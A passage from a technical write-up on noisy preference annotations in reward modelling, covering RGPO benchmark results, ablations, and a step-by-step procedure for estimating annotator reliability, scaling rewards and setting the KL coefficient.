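| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
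| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO improved 22 of the 24 results, though most gains were small. The largest came where the baseline had failed. On HelpSteer2, SimPO reduced Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% before training to 6.1%, and RGPO recovered only part of the loss. The study lists a single random seed, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

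The ablations, with Llama and DPO on MultiPref, separate the effects of relabeling and weighting:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Loss weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Inferred labels and tie removal only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| DPO after removing low-confidence annotations | 36.1% | 45.2% |

It is unclear whether the weights helped. Weighting alone did slightly worse than plain DPO on Arena-Hard. Adding it to relabeling gained 1.2 points, but the Arena-Hard result varied between 44.3% and 46.6% as c changed from 0.5 to 3, with no clear trend. The best AlpacaEval 2 result, 39.1%, came at c = 3, where the weights range only from 0.50 to 0.66.

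Filtering could explain much of the rest. RGPO raised the share of comparisons removed as ties from 12% to 29%, which left 7,424 for training instead of 9,177. The number of training comparisons and the time per epoch both fell by 19%, so the faster training that Huang and colleagues report probably comes from the smaller dataset.

A filtering test in the RGPO paper removed annotations that annotators had marked as unconfident or random guesses. These were only 4% of the annotations (1,712 of 41,844), yet removing them raised the Arena-Hard score by 1.5 points, compared with 2.9 for RGPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the gains were 0.5 points for filtering and 2.8 for RGPO. Filtering may therefore explain about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard and a fifth on AlpacaEval 2. A closer test would remove the 29% of comparisons on which annotators were most divided and train plain DPO on the rest.

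RGPO also doesn't correct the reward scale. It turns every remaining vote into a definite label and uses reliability only to weight the loss, so it can't put rewards for the coding and medical prompts on the same scale.

### A procedure for a small team

Suppose a team has 20 annotators, a budget of 12,000 labels, and prompts about coding and medicine. Each annotator supplies 600 labels.

All 20 annotators label the same 100 comparisons, half on coding and half on medicine, with medium-sized differences in quality between the responses. Each annotator also repeats 20 comparisons with the responses in the opposite order and answers 20 gold questions. Each annotator's other 460 labels go to comparisons that nobody else labels. The team assigns these at random where qualifications allow. The shared comparisons, repeats and gold questions make up 23% of the labels. The team records the annotator's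 identity, the order of the responses, ties and response times, and asks about accuracy separately from overall preference.

**Choosing the model.** The choice depends on the overlap:

| Available labels | Model |
|---|---|
| No annotator identities | Pooled rewards |
| Identities, but different annotators for each topic | Pooled rewards until the team can collect shared comparisons |
| Some overlap, but fewer than about 50 labels each | Pooled rewards, or slopes with strong shrinkage |
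| Overlap across topics and at least 100 labels each | A slope for each annotator, with shrinkage |
| At least 100 labels from each annotator on each topic | A slope for each annotator and topic, with outside evidence to fix each topic's scale |

This team can fit a slope for each annotator. It drops anyone who does no better than chance on the gold questions. It also includes a small flip rate for everyone, to allow for careless mistakes. If the remaining annotators get 3% of the gold questions wrong, the flip rate is about 3%. The team estimates the slopes on comparisons that the reward model has not trained on.

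To set the unit of reward, the team keeps a fixed set of prompts, with several responses to each from the reference model, and measures the typical standard deviation of rewards among responses to the same prompt. If it is 1.6, the team divides all rewards by 1.6 and multiplies all slopes by 1.6. It uses one number for all prompts to preserve differences in stakes between them.

**Setting λ.** The team sets the KL coefficient, λ, after fixing the unit of reward. If rewards under the reference policy are roughly normal with standard deviation s, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is s²/(2λ²). For s = 1 and a target of 2 nats, λ is 0.5. The team also tries values on either side, such as 0.35 and 0.7, and has people compare the resulting policies.

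A team using DPO can take the slopes from a small reward model and set β = γₖλ for each label. At λ = 0.5, annotators with slopes of 2 and 0.2 get β values of 1 and 0.1. The team can divide the whole loss by the average β to keep β from changing the overall learning speed. Dividing each label's loss by its own β instead would remove the extra influence that reliable labels should have.

**Checking on held-out annotators.** In a trial run, the team trains the reward model without four of the annotators, then fits a slope to each of those four annotators' labels on each topic. In the earlier example, where the learned gaps on coding and medical prompts were 2 and 0.2 times the true ones, a new annotator with a true slope of 1 would have fitted slopes of 0.5 on coding and 5 on medicine. If the ratio between the coding and medical slopes is similar for all four, the reward scale probably differs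 between the topics, though one topic may be harder for everyone. If the ratio varies from person to person, differences in the annotators' skills are a more likely cause.

The team also compares the log loss of the corrected and pooled rewards on these labels, using half of each person's labels to estimate a slope and the other half to test the rewards. Label-flipping experiments by Shen and colleagues showed that accuracy is a poor guide here.

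The team compares the average KL on each topic before and after the correction. For small policy changes, KL grows with the square of the prompt scale factor, so a tenfold difference in scale produces a hundredfold difference in KL when the stakes are equal. Experts should read outputs from the prompts with the lowest KL. If those outputs still contain serious errors that the reference model also makes, the reward gaps on those prompts are probably too small.

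### Signs of failure

A few reliable annotators can dominate the reward, so that it largely reflects their tastes and blind spots. If two of the 20 have slopes of 3 and the others have slopes of 0.5, those two supply 80% of the information about small gaps. Methods that choose annotators for the information they add, which Liu and colleagues review, can make this imbalance worse by sending the same people more comparisons.

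The team can keep the slopes inside the logistic function to preserve the scale, and give the two annotators a loss weight of 0.25, which cuts their share of the information to half. The fit loses some precision, but more people influence the reward. Before discounting anyone with a low slope, the team should check how often that person repeats their own labels, because a high repeat rate may mean that their values differ from those of the other annotators.

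Several other patterns suggest that the correction has gone wrong:

- The largest reward gaps are on comparisons that the noisiest annotators labeled, which suggests that the model has memorized their labels.
- Slopes keep rising during training, or change greatly when the team splits the data differently.
- Most annotators do well on gold questions but have negative slopes, which suggests that the fit has reversed the reward.
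- The policy improves on benchmarks only for one random seed or one setting of the correction.

If the corrected reward does not have lower log loss than the pooled reward on held-out annotators, the team should train on the pooled reward and spend any remaining budget on shared comparisons.
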